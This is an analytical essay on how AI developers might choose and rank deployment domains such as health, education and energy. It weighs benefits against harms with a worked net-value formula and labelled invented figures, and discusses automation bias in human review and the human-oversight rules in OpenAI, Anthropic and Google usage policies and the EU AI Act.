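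The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, applies these ideas to AI in its essay *Preparing for Launch*. It argues that the order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do, and that people can change that order. Markets tend to neglect protective technologies whose benefits go to everyone, so somebody else has to speed them up. IFP cites Operation Warp Speed, the US government programme that helped produce a Covid vaccine in nine months, more than ten times faster than normal. IFP addresses its argument mainly to governments, but an AI developer that accepts it should favor protective uses when choosing domains.

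By this standard, health, education and energy each contain very different uses. The table gives a rough sorting.

| Domain | Uses that protect against large dangers | Uses that help in other ways | Abilities that could add to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Detecting outbreaks early; developing vaccines quickly | Checking diagnoses; treating rare diseases | Designing proteins and genomes |
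| Education | Few direct ones | Tutoring; planning lessons | Few direct ones |
| Energy | Repairing flaws in grid software; replacing fossil fuels | Cheaper electricity; scheduling maintenance | Finding flaws in grid software |

Health has the strongest case for serving the company's wider goals, mostly because of uses that patients never see. Anthropic supports some of these, including help for health ministries with disease surveillance. A chatbot that explains test results may be valuable, but it does little to stop a pandemic. Better education might make a population more resilient, but slowly and in ways that are hard to measure, so a company would need another reason to choose it. Energy is the hardest to classify because clean power is a safer substitute for fossil fuels, but cheap power can also run more data centres. People who fear the rapid development of more capable AI would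 see that as a drawback.

IFP thinks the original idea of differential technology development is incomplete because it focuses on the risks of new technologies and neglects the benefits of speeding them up. IFP therefore wants to speed up humanitarian research as well as defence. It cites global health grantmaker Jacob Trefethen's list of achievable medical technologies, including vaccines against malaria and adult tuberculosis, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year. A company that ranked uses only by the new dangers they prevent could miss opportunities on this scale.

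A further objection, a practical one, is that nobody can predict the order in which technologies will arrive well enough to choose between them. The chips that now train AI models descend from chips for video games, and Google's efforts to improve its search engine led to the transformer, the design behind almost all frontier models. IFP gives both examples, but responds that people can watch for dangerous abilities as they emerge and build defences before those abilities become widespread. Frontier developers are well placed to do this because they see what a new model can do before anyone else.

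How much a head start helps depends on the domain. In cybersecurity, a defender can find a flaw using the same AI an attacker would use, and can often repair it quickly. IFP thinks speeding up defence may be enough there. Parts of biology are more dangerous because a virus could spread faster than anyone could distribute vaccines or install air-cleaning lights. For these, IFP also wants to restrict who can get the dangerous technology. For example, it proposes that companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders and customers.

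### When training for medicine spills over

A developer that makes a model better at biology to help patients may also make it more useful to someone trying to build a biological weapon. IFP warns that systems able to speed up medical research broadly could have this effect. Both uses require much of the same knowledge, because vaccine designers have to understand how a pathogen infects people and how its proteins work.

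Anthropic reports that its models have become substantially better at chemistry, bioinformatics and protein design. With a biology research centre, it has also developed a standard that helps AI agents operate laboratory equipment safely, and early users cut the time to connect their devices from weeks to hours. These could be excellent tools for finding treatments for neglected diseases, but they could also remove some obstacles for an attacker, who would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. The field's harmless purpose doesn't show how large this danger is.

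New abilities can also spread far beyond the product they were developed for, as LearnLM's teaching skills spread to Gemini. If a developer handled protein design the same way, people outside medicine could gain the ability unless the developer restricted it.

GPT-4o did its work for Penda without special medical training, which suggests that staying out of a domain doesn't stop a model from becoming capable in it. A company that declined all work in the life sciences could still end up with a model that knows dangerous biology. Developers therefore need to test what each model can do, whatever domains they plan to use it in, and decide in advance what level of dangerous ability would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets out its deployment criteria in its Preparedness Framework (its policy on severe risks) and in system cards, which report how it tested each model.

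If a model is useful to medicine but too dangerous for general release, a developer can give different people different levels of access. OpenAI expects it may have to limit some models to trusted users or controlled settings, or release technologies an AI has developed instead of the AI itself. For example, a vetted vaccine laboratory could use a model's full abilities in biology while the public used a health chatbot that refused the most dangerous requests. The laboratory could then publish a vaccine design without giving anyone else the model.

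Restricted access disadvantages the people these programmes are meant to help. A small laboratory in a country with many neglected diseases may find it much harder than a famous university to prove that it is a legitimate research institution. A developer that justifies life-science training by the needs of poorer countries should make sure that researchers there can pass its checks.

### Do visible benefits fulfil the mission?

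OpenAI's mission and Anthropic's duty as a public benefit corporation both call for spreading AI's benefits widely. If a company's programmes reach people the market would leave out, and actually help them, they fulfil part of that aim.

The company has to show that people benefit. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West direct the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the AI industry. They argue that companies must first do better at showing that AI benefits society. Anthropic admits that its projects are new and that many of their effects will take time to appear. Even good evidence can leave doubts. Penda's clinicians made fewer errors with AI Consult, but their patients did not report feeling significantly better. A company can publish the number of schools or clinics with free access to a model much more easily than the effect on pupils and patients, but that number is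 weak evidence of the effect.

Benefits can also be held up by problems that a better model can't fix. Many people in the AI industry expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Kapoor and colleagues give the usual reply, that AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. They think too many people end the discussion there, without asking how regulators and researchers could make trials faster, for instance by doing some of the testing in computer simulations. A company that says it chose medicine to cure diseases should therefore have a plan for what happens after its AI finds a promising drug.

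Some critics would be dissatisfied even if the benefits were large. *How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, argues that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate power, resources and decision-making in an engineering elite. A health ministry could get excellent software but have no say over its price, its design or when the developer withdraws it. People in that country would benefit from AI but have less control over their own health system.

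Anthropic works with health ministries and is creating shared tools that they can use with any company's model. These should partly solve the problem by making it easier for the ministries to change suppliers. The Mayo Clinic will have even more control, because it will own the model it develops with Microsoft. But Mayo has expertise and data that Microsoft wants, and few clinics in poor countries could negotiate such an arrangement. A developer could give those clinics some security by promising long notice before ending free access, and by helping them keep their data in a form that other systems can read.

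### Revenue, safety research and the race

On one view, even an ordinary commercial product contributes to safety. Safety research on frontier models is expensive, partly because researchers need access to the most capable models. A company that earns money from hospitals, schools and power companies can spend some of it on this research. It can also keep its models at the frontier, where its safety work may be most relevant.

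The argument depends on how the company spends the additional revenue, because the same money can pay for a larger model that creates new risks. At a company like Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, computing bills could easily absorb the revenue from a new domain. IFP estimated that technical research on misuse and misalignment receives roughly $100 million a year, though this figure may miss some work inside companies. A company could make its argument far more convincing by reserving a fixed share of a domain's revenue for safety research and letting an auditor confirm how it spent the money.

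This argument is also hard to combine with the one about mission. Free access for a rural clinic may help people the market neglects, but it brings in no money for safety. A profitable contract with a large hospital does bring in money, but the hospital would probably have bought AI from another company anyway. A company can do both kinds of work, but it shouldn't claim both justifications for the same project without showing that each applies.

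Critics suspect that companies also use good causes as cover for a race to build the most powerful AI. Suleyman rejected the idea of a race to AGI when he launched his team in 2025, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the launch as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in an expensive and crowded race. Suleyman acknowledged "immense competitive pressure" and warned that less safe systems might develop faster than safer ones. By the following June, he was promising to keep developers "at the absolute frontier". He may sincerely care about medicine and also be determined not to fall behind.

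The companies answer that they will limit what they build. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quotes Suleyman as saying "if we can't align it we should not build it". It also reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that nobody can reduce AI's risks to zero, but that the right choices can make them very small.

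Suleyman's rule is the clearest of these, but it needs somebody with the authority to stop the work and a test for whether a system is aligned. In 2025 he wrote that nobody he had met could say how to keep a superintelligence safe. Seven months later, he described Microsoft's new models as building blocks for one. He could reply that Microsoft will stop if the problem is still unsolved when the models become dangerous, but without a published test, outsiders can't tell how close Microsoft is to that point.

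A company's motives matter less if its good causes don't need a more powerful model. Penda reduced errors with GPT-4o, which is far from the frontier today, and MAI-DxO improves many companies' models. Much of the benefit in clinics could therefore come from using existing AI better. More capable systems could still help a great deal with discovering new drugs or solving fusion, but a company that uses medicine to justify training its next frontier model should be able to name the medical problems its current one can't solve.

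### Questions for a board

A company's directors could ask these questions of anyone who says that a domain serves the company's wider goals. A hospital, school system or utility could ask its supplier most of them.

- What could the model do if somebody removed it from this product, and who would be able to use it that way?
- Which specific lesson from an earlier deployment changed a later decision, and could the company have learned it from a smaller trial?
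- Does this use protect people from a large danger, or does it help them in some other way? If it protects them, what has to be ready before the danger arrives?
- Which other models and products will gain the abilities that the company trains for this domain? Who will test them for misuse, and what result would lead the company to restrict access?
- If the AI works perfectly, what could still prevent people from benefiting, and is anyone working on that?
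- Who outside the company has measured the benefit, and what say do the people affected have in how the AI works and when it goes away?
- How much of the revenue will pay for safety research, and who will check?
- Would an older or smaller model do the job nearly as well?
- Would the company still choose this domain if it brought no advantage over competitors?
- What finding would make the company stop, and who has the authority to stop it?

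## Comparing candidate uses by benefit, possible harm and testability

A company that has decided to deploy AI in health still has to choose between, for example, a symptom chatbot for the public and a tool that checks clinicians' decisions. The chatbot might reach ten times as many people, but nobody would check its answers for mistakes before patients saw them. To compare the two, the company needs estimates of benefit and harm in the same units, and some idea of how reliable those estimates are.

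### A ranking procedure

1. Describe each use: who will use the AI, in what setting, what people will do with its output, and what they would do without it.
2. Pick out any use in which one fault could hurt a large share of the people reached at the same time. Judge it separately, by its worst plausible failure.
3. For every other use, estimate the number of people reached, the gain per person, the share of that gain that would not happen otherwise, and the chance and size of severe harm. Give the uncertain ones a low and a high value.
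4. Calculate the net value, and find the harm rate at which it falls to zero.
5. Find out whether a test could show, before launch, that the true harm rate is below that level.
6. Rank the uses by net value, but give each use its pessimistic value until a test rules that value out.

The formula for step 4 is:

net value = N × u × (g − r × s)

N is the number of people reached, and u is the counterfactual share, the part of the benefit that would not have happened without the deployment. The gain per person is g, the chance of severe harm is r, and the size of that harm is s. Both g and s must use the same unit, which could be years of healthy life, months of learning or money. If money or engineers' time is scarce, the company should also divide the net value by the amount of that resource the use needs.

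### Estimating the benefit

The people reached are those whose treatment, lessons or electricity supply could change because of the AI. For Penda's AI Consult, that means the patients, not the clinicians.

The gain per person, g, is an average over everyone reached, including those who gain nothing. The FDA assesses the benefit of a new medical device by its type, its size, the probability that a patient will experience it and how long it lasts, according to National Law Review's summary of the FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations* (2019). Multiplying size, probability and duration gives g. If one person in 500 gains a year of good health, g is 0.002 years, or about 18 hours.

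A gain also has to be measured against a baseline. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an AI's usefulness as the change in what a person can do, and offers two baselines. One is how people who have the AI would do at that moment without it, which is used to measure immediate help. The other is how they did before they ever used it, which is used to measure lasting change. An AI tutor that hands out answers could give plenty of immediate help but produce no lasting change. Mondal and Bhardwaj also want separate results for each group of users, because a good average can hide serious harm to a minority.

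The benefit of a use also depends on what happens after the AI has done its job. Kudymowa points out in *What does AI progress mean for health systems* that AI screening may find more patients than clinics have the drugs or staff to treat. Patients then wait for treatment instead of a test, and those still waiting gain almost nothing.

To estimate the counterfactual share, a company can list what the same people would probably do without its AI. They might use a rival's AI or ordinary software, ask a nurse, or do nothing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a scoring guide for outside reviewers that covers whether an AI outperforms both the existing arrangement and simpler non-AI alternatives.

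The counterfactual share depends on who is deciding. If OpenAI had refused to supply GPT-4o, Penda could probably have switched to another company's model, so OpenAI's share was small. Penda's own share was close to 1, because the alternative was clinicians working without any such tool. The share also depends on timing. If a rival would offer an equally good product in a year, and the company is looking three years ahead, its share is only about one-third.

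### Estimating the harm

The harm rate, r, is how much the AI raises the chance that a person it reaches will suffer severe harm. A developer can estimate r partly from its own tests and records, but the size of the harm, s, depends on what happens to people afterwards. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) notes that the same incident can have different severities depending on whether one looks at the immediate harm or at a secondary one. A missed heart attack, for example, injures the patient at once and may cost the family its income later. A developer will usually need a hospital's or school's help to estimate s.

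Harm is smaller if somebody can undo it. The EU AI Act's *Article 7* lists reversibility among the criteria that the European Commission must consider before adding a use to the high-risk list. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission must also consider how widely people use the AI, how many it could harm, whether those people can opt out, and how large and likely the benefits are. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but companies can already use the criteria to compare possible uses.

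*HALF* (2025), a method for testing language models for unfairness, also considers whether harm is immediate or builds up gradually. Gradual harm is harder to notice, and more people are harmed the longer it continues. Suppose an AI reaches a million people spread evenly over a year and severely harms one in 1,000. It will have harmed about 19 people if the deployer notices and stops it after a week, and about 500 if that takes six months.

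A good test has realistic cases, a reliable way to recognise a wrong answer, and enough cases to detect the harm rate that matters. OMB, the White House's budget office, requires US federal agencies to test AI systems before using them in decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency that can't see a system's code or data can query the system or give the vendor test data to run, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. A small trial can also serve as a test. OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from its minimum safeguards if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and, where possible, people can opt out.

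### Three invented uses

All the figures in this table are invented. They cover one year, and the gains and harms are in years of healthy life.

| | A: symptom chatbot for the public | B: checking tool for clinicians | C: adviser to grid operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached (N) | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Counterfactual share (u) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Gain per person (g) | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
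| Chance of severe harm (r) | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.01 |
| Size of severe harm (s) | 5 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Net value | +750 | +351 | +750 |
| Net value if r is ten times higher | −1,500 | +270 | −1,500 |
| Harm rate at which net value is zero | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.04 |

For the chatbot, the expected harm per person is 0.0001 × 5, or 0.0005 years. Subtracting this from the gain of 0.002 leaves 0.0015. The counterfactual share reduces the million people to 500,000, and 500,000 × 0.0015 is 750 years of healthy life. If the harm rate is really 0.001, the expected harm rises to 0.005, which is more than the gain, and the result is a loss of 1,500 years.

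On the best guesses, the chatbot is worth more than twice as much as the clinicians' tool. But its benefit disappears if its harm rate is four times the estimate, compared with forty times for the tool. If the chance that the chatbot's true rate is the higher one is more than about one in five, the tool is the better choice, even if its own true rate is also the higher one.

Testability should be one of the criteria because whether the chatbot does more good than harm depends on its harm rate, which is unknown. If the company thinks the two rates are equally likely, launching without a test is worth −375 on average, so it shouldn't launch untested. With a reliable test, it could launch only if the rate turned out to be low, which is worth +375 on average before the cost of the test. But an ordinary test of 300 cases may not be enough, because it would probably find no severe harm at either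 rate.

The formula applies the counterfactual share to harm as well as benefit. This is right if people would otherwise use a similar chatbot with the same faults. But if they would otherwise phone a nurse whose advice is just as good and doesn't cause these harms, the chatbot exposes them to risk with no added benefit. The calculation should then be N × (u × g − r × s), which gives +500 at the lower harm rate and −4,000 at the higher one.

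Adding up benefits and harms also raises a moral objection. Even at the lower harm rate, the chatbot severely harms about 100 people, who lose five years each, while a million people gain an average of 18 hours. Many people would deny that small gains for some can make up for a severe loss to others, particularly if those harmed are children or patients with no other service to turn to. A company that agrees can set a maximum acceptable harm rate that does not rise with the number of users.

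### When one fault reaches everyone

The grid adviser has the same net value as the chatbot, but its harm is concentrated in rare years. The chatbot severely harms roughly 100 people every year. The grid adviser harms nobody in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year it causes a long blackout that affects all 500,000 people, who together lose 25,000 years of healthy life.

The formula treats these as equivalent, which is misleading for a disaster of this kind. One problem is that the harm rate is almost impossible to measure. A million separate conversations provide a million observations, but one grid with half a million customers provides only one a year. If the true chance of a blackout were one in ten a year, the net value would be −1,500, but there would still be a 35% chance of no blackout in ten years.

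Harm per person also grows when many people are harmed at once. A hospital can take patients from a neighbourhood without power, but not if every hospital in the region is running on generators. If this raised the average harm from 0.05 to 0.3 years, the net value would fall to −500. A chatbot's developer can also learn from the first few injuries and prevent others, but the grid adviser's first serious failure might cause the whole disaster. The company should ask how bad the worst plausible failure would be, what would stop it spreading, and whether operators could manage without the AI.

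Chatbots can also fail many users at once. If an update makes a chatbot worse at recognising strokes, every user gets the worse version at about the same time.

Using several companies' models gives less protection than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same pattern in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Across 568 questions, the correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

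Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each chose a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had picked its interviewees at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because good judges should agree about weak applicants, but applicants whom the models misjudge will have trouble finding an employer whose model judges them correctly.

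### How outside analysts have compared uses

In February 2026, Rethink Priorities published *AI for Health*, a study of where AI could do the most for health. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, commissioned it. The researchers listed 258 organisations in about a week, had Claude and ChatGPT judge how likely each was to use frontier AI, and checked the more promising ones by hand. They then identified eight ways AI could improve health and built rough cost-effectiveness models for six.

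| How AI could improve health | Potential cost-effectiveness | Likely need for philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting outbreaks earlier | High | High |
| Helping with diagnosis | High | Low to medium |
| Supporting clinicians' decisions | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Detecting substandard or fake medicines | Moderate | Medium |
| Making services more efficient | Low to medium | Medium |
| Changing patients' behaviour | Low | Low |
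| Planning with better data | Not assessed | High |
| Reducing administration | Not assessed, but likely low | Low |

The best use was estimated to be more than a thousand times as cost-effective as the worst. Some of this difference probably comes from guesswork, because the researchers warn that modest changes in their assumptions could alter the results. They also withheld the figures for individual organisations, so outsiders can't check them. But even a hundredfold difference would make the choice of use within health very important.

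The column on philanthropy is a rough guide to the counterfactual share. If customers will pay for a product, some company will probably supply it anyway. Delft Imaging, whose software looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, supports itself without donors. EPIWATCH, which scans news and social media for signs of outbreaks, depends entirely on grants and other contributions. Support for EPIWATCH is therefore more likely to produce something that wouldn't otherwise exist. Anthropic prefers areas where markets fall short for the same reason. EPIWATCH improves health only if officials act on its warnings, and Rethink Priorities found little evidence on whether they do.

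Much of the value in the models came from testing or treating more people rather than greater accuracy. This is one reason poorer countries, where many people go without care, looked more promising than rich ones. A tool that saves clinicians time won't help much if the shortage is of drugs or money. Rethink Priorities' later report, *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?*, advises funders to pay for local infrastructure and training along with the AI, and not to favour a project merely because it is new.

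The study has two weaknesses for a company that wants to rank its own options. It doesn't separate the effect of the AI from that of the equipment, training and new procedures that usually come with it. And most of the risks it lists for each use are reasons the benefit might not appear, not ways the AI could injure someone, so the company would have to estimate the harm itself.

*Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Sectoral Transformation* (Buenaventura, Shenk and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, placed health care, finance, transport, and climate and energy on a scale of AI capability. Most AI in all four sectors was at the lower levels, though energy and transport were starting to move towards systems that run by themselves for long periods. The main concerns included jobs and unequal access in health care, market stability in finance, and inaccurate models,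 rising emissions and competition for resources in energy.

The comparison can help a company see where people may soon have less time to correct an AI's mistakes. But it doesn't cover education or rank the uses within a sector.

### How rankings go wrong

A company may count users as if they were benefits. OpenAI's count of people who ask ChatGPT about health care, for example, is only an estimate of N, the number of users. More users make a harmful use worse. At the higher harm rate, doubling the hypothetical chatbot's users would double the loss to 3,000 years of healthy life.

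Several organisations may also claim the same benefit. If three companies offer equally good tutors to the same million pupils and each claims the full gain, together they will report three times the benefit the pupils received. Each company has an interest in a high estimate of how much of the gain would not have happened without it, so somebody outside the company should make that estimate.

A single score for a whole domain hides the most important differences between its uses. Suppose a health programme contains nine uses worth +100 each and one worth −1,500. The total is −600, so a company that looked only at the total would abandon nine good uses. If there were 20 good uses, the total would be +500, and the company would keep the harmful one. OMB avoids this by having agencies judge each use by its specific output, and adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically take a use out of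 the high-impact category.

Agencies can still change a use's risk label without changing the AI. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) traced individual uses through the government's published lists in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*. Of 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 fell outside the new high-impact category a year later. The agencies no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for those 44, and in most cases they gave no reason for the change or only a stock sentence. A company that lowers a use's risk score should record what changed.

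Choosing the use that is easiest to measure is also risky, because convenient measures can mislead. Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases in which they did. One widely used system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's validation but missed 67% of cases in practice. Another system used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were, and enrolled too few Black patients as a result.

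If testability counts in the ranking, companies might drop any use whose benefits are hard to measure. They can avoid this by insisting on a good test for severe harm while accepting more uncertainty about the benefit. For example, nobody knows how many infections an earlier outbreak warning would prevent, but a health ministry can limit the harm from false alarms by checking each warning before acting on it, while it finds out how useful the warnings are.

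## Setting the AI's role and who is responsible for it

Once a company has picked a use, somebody has to decide what the AI may do and what people must still do. "AI for prescriptions" could mean software that looks up doses or software that orders the drug. The second needs much stronger safeguards, and it is less obvious who should be responsible for a wrong prescription.

### Six roles for an AI

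| Role | What the AI does | What a person still does | How it typically goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Supplies facts or measurements | Works out what they mean and decides | A fact is wrong or missing |
| Drafts | Writes something for a person to finish | Corrects and completes it | Nobody notices an omission |
| Checks | Comments on a decision a person has made | Decides whether to change it | The AI misses a mistake, and people take that as approval |
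| Recommends | Proposes a decision before the person makes one | Chooses | The person adopts a bad proposal |
| Acts with approval | Prepares an action and carries it out once somebody agrees | Says yes or no | Approval becomes a habit |
| Acts alone | Decides and acts | Supervises and steps in | Harm happens before anyone notices |

The roles are ordered from least to most consequential, but that order holds only when everything else is equal, which is often not the case. Software that orders more bandages on its own is less dangerous than a chatbot that only gives information to someone with chest pain. The label can also mislead. If a chatbot mentions that pain like this usually passes, its developer may call that information, but the person may take it as a recommendation to stay home. A company should therefore classify a use by what people will do with the output.

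Penda's AI Consult mainly checks clinicians' work, because it comments on a diagnosis or prescription only after the clinician has entered it. GridMind makes recommendations, and LearnLM drafted messages in the Eedi trial. Tutors approved so many of those drafts almost unchanged, however, that LearnLM came close to acting with human approval.

If Penda moved AI Consult up one step, so that it recommended a diagnosis before the clinician entered one, it might suggest diseases the clinician would never have considered. But a wrong suggestion would become the clinician's starting point. At present, the main danger is that the tool shows a green tick beside a mistake. Penda would also lose its record of what clinicians think before they see the advice, which helps it measure whether the tool improves anything.

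The next step up for GridMind would be to carry out switching operations once an operator agreed. That would require connecting it to the equipment, which would give attackers a new way in, and a lost connection could leave a sequence of operations half finished. Without the tutor's approval, LearnLM's five known factual errors would have gone straight to pupils.

A company can also move a use down the scale. Software that makes too many mistakes to recommend diagnoses safely may still be useful for checking diagnoses that clinicians have already made.

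### Does a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It weakens the assurance companies often give when people worry about an AI's mistakes, which is that a human reviews its output. Researchers first described the bias in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review of the risks to clinical practice, distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt.

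*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. For each image, it suggested a category on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers had simulated the product, making its first ten suggestions correct to establish trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

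| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. The experiment compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones, not with unaided reading, so some of the gap may be because correct suggestions helped. An AI that is wrong on 30% of images would also be a poor product. A better one would make fewer mistakes, but its users might become less alert to them.

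*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a second experiment that did include a baseline. In this simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, correct AI advice made participants much more likely to decide accurately. Wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below the baseline, so some of them would have done better without AI.

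Evidence from a real clinical setting is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of the chatbot PreA. The researchers tested whether a statistical classifier could tell the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who didn't. The classifier did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. The physicians apparently weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. But the analysis doesn't show how they reacted when the chatbot was wrong. If they accepted a bad suggestion once in 50 visits, their notes as a whole would hardly change.

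Reviewers can also be very effective. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in the notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The task probably explains much of the difference from the mammogram experiment, because a clinician who was in the room can check the note against what they remember the patient saying, while a radiologist looking at an ambiguous shadow has no such memory to check the suggestion against.

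A deployer can't assume that its reviewers will catch any particular share of an AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 answers and 200 are wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes, 20 get through, but if they catch 20%, 160 do. A deployer can estimate its reviewers' rate by giving them invented cases, some with known errors, under normal working conditions.

### What a reviewer needs

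Reviewers need enough time to check an AI's drafts, even when an organisation bought the AI to save time. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, 100 notes would take seven and a half hours. A hospital that plans for ten seconds of review per draft is allowing far less time than these clinicians took. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians edited nearly all the AI-drafted replies to patients that they used, and that the time savings were inconsistent.

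The reviewer also has to be competent in the subject. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. This is a serious problem for programmes in places with few specialists, because the people who could benefit most from the AI's knowledge are also less able to notice its errors.

A competent reviewer is of limited use without independent information. A doctor who sees only an AI's summary of a patient's record can't find what the summary left out. People also defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to verify. Asking the AI to explain its answer doesn't reliably solve this, and sometimes increases trust in a wrong answer. The reviewer should have the original record, test result or instrument reading and, where possible, reach a judgement before seeing the AI's. AI Consult's design encourages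 this order because the clinician writes first.

Finally, reviewers need the authority to reject the AI's advice. If accepting it takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification, many will accept it when they are busy. A manager who criticises staff for disagreeing with the software has the same effect. Reviewers with this authority will sometimes reject good advice, as Penda's clinicians did, but without it they would take the blame for errors they had no power to prevent.

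In some uses, nobody can meet these conditions. For example, a person can't meaningfully review an action that has to happen within a second. The deployer then has to give the AI a smaller role, limit its actions with separate equipment, or argue that the AI is safer without a reviewer. That argument is plausible. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. But the deployer would need evidence about the AI working alone in the intended setting, and written test cases would not be enough.

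### What developers require of deployers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all require human involvement in some sensitive uses, but their rules differ enough to affect a deployer's choice of model.

Anthropic has the most detailed rules. A "qualified person" must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, plus a licence where the law requires one, and remains responsible for what the organisation delivers or decides. The organisation must also tell the person affected that AI helped produce the advice or decision. Anthropic exempts general information, internal drafts, and explanations of a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given. It also waives human review for some decisions wholly in someone's favour, such as approving insurance cover for care a clinician has ordered. A wrong approval usually harms that person less than a wrong refusal.

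When an AI controls hazardous equipment without a human approving its commands, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must go to a safe state if it loses its connection to the model, and something other than the model must enforce limits such as those on voltage, pressure or dose. These are good engineering rules because they still work when the model is wrong. They wouldn't apply to GridMind in its present role, since it only advises.

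OpenAI requires customers to have a human review high-stakes actions and forbids them to suggest that the AI holds professional credentials. It can grant exceptions to approved partners. The rules don't apply to OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT Health.

Google takes a blunter approach in its terms for the Gemini API, which software makers use to connect their products to its models. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) bar customers from using the service in clinical practice, to give medical advice, or in any way that a medical device regulator oversees. They also bar apps aimed at people under 18 or likely to be used by them. Customers of Google's cloud business have separate terms, so these bans don't cover every route to Gemini. The broader *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires human supervision when automated decisions could materially harm people's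 rights in high-risk domains. Its examples of these domains include health care and insurance but not education or energy. Google may allow exceptions where the public benefit is large.

These rules limit Penda's freedom to change the model behind AI Consult. If Penda switched to Claude, it would probably have to tell patients that AI was involved. It couldn't use Gemini through the API at all. A deployer should check the rules for every backup model it might switch to, even if only during an outage.

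It should also recheck them regularly. In 2025, Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only to output that reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The current version, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, has no such general limit. That month, OpenAI widened its rule on high-stakes "decisions" to cover actions, including transactions and submissions.

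### How far developers enforce these rules

All three companies monitor for misuse and can restrict or close accounts. Monitoring works best for violations that are visible in the text, such as a request for malware. A conversation with a model rarely shows whether a nurse read the answer before the patient did or had time to think about it. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page gives examples of the misuse Google looks for, including fraud and attempts to bypass safety protections, but not missing human supervision.

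OpenAI required app makers to get its approval in advance until October 2022 and to register their apps until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring for violations. Reviewing every app would probably be impractical now. But OpenAI still requires approval for national security and law enforcement uses, so it could also require it for a narrow group of medical or grid uses. It would take less work to ask large deployers in these domains who reviews the output, how long each review takes and how many planted errors the reviewers catch.

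The rules also protect the companies that write them. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, lawyers say such terms shift responsibility to users. Google makes customers solely responsible for what its AI agents do on their behalf. A contract between a developer and a clinic can settle which of them pays, but an injured patient who never signed it may still have a claim against either.

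### How the EU AI Act sorts uses

Unlike usage policies, the AI Act is law. It bans a few practices, including most uses of AI to infer pupils' emotions in schools. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, and for some other AI, such as chatbots, it requires that people be told they are dealing with AI. A use can be high-risk because it is listed in the Act's Annex III or because it falls under EU product law.

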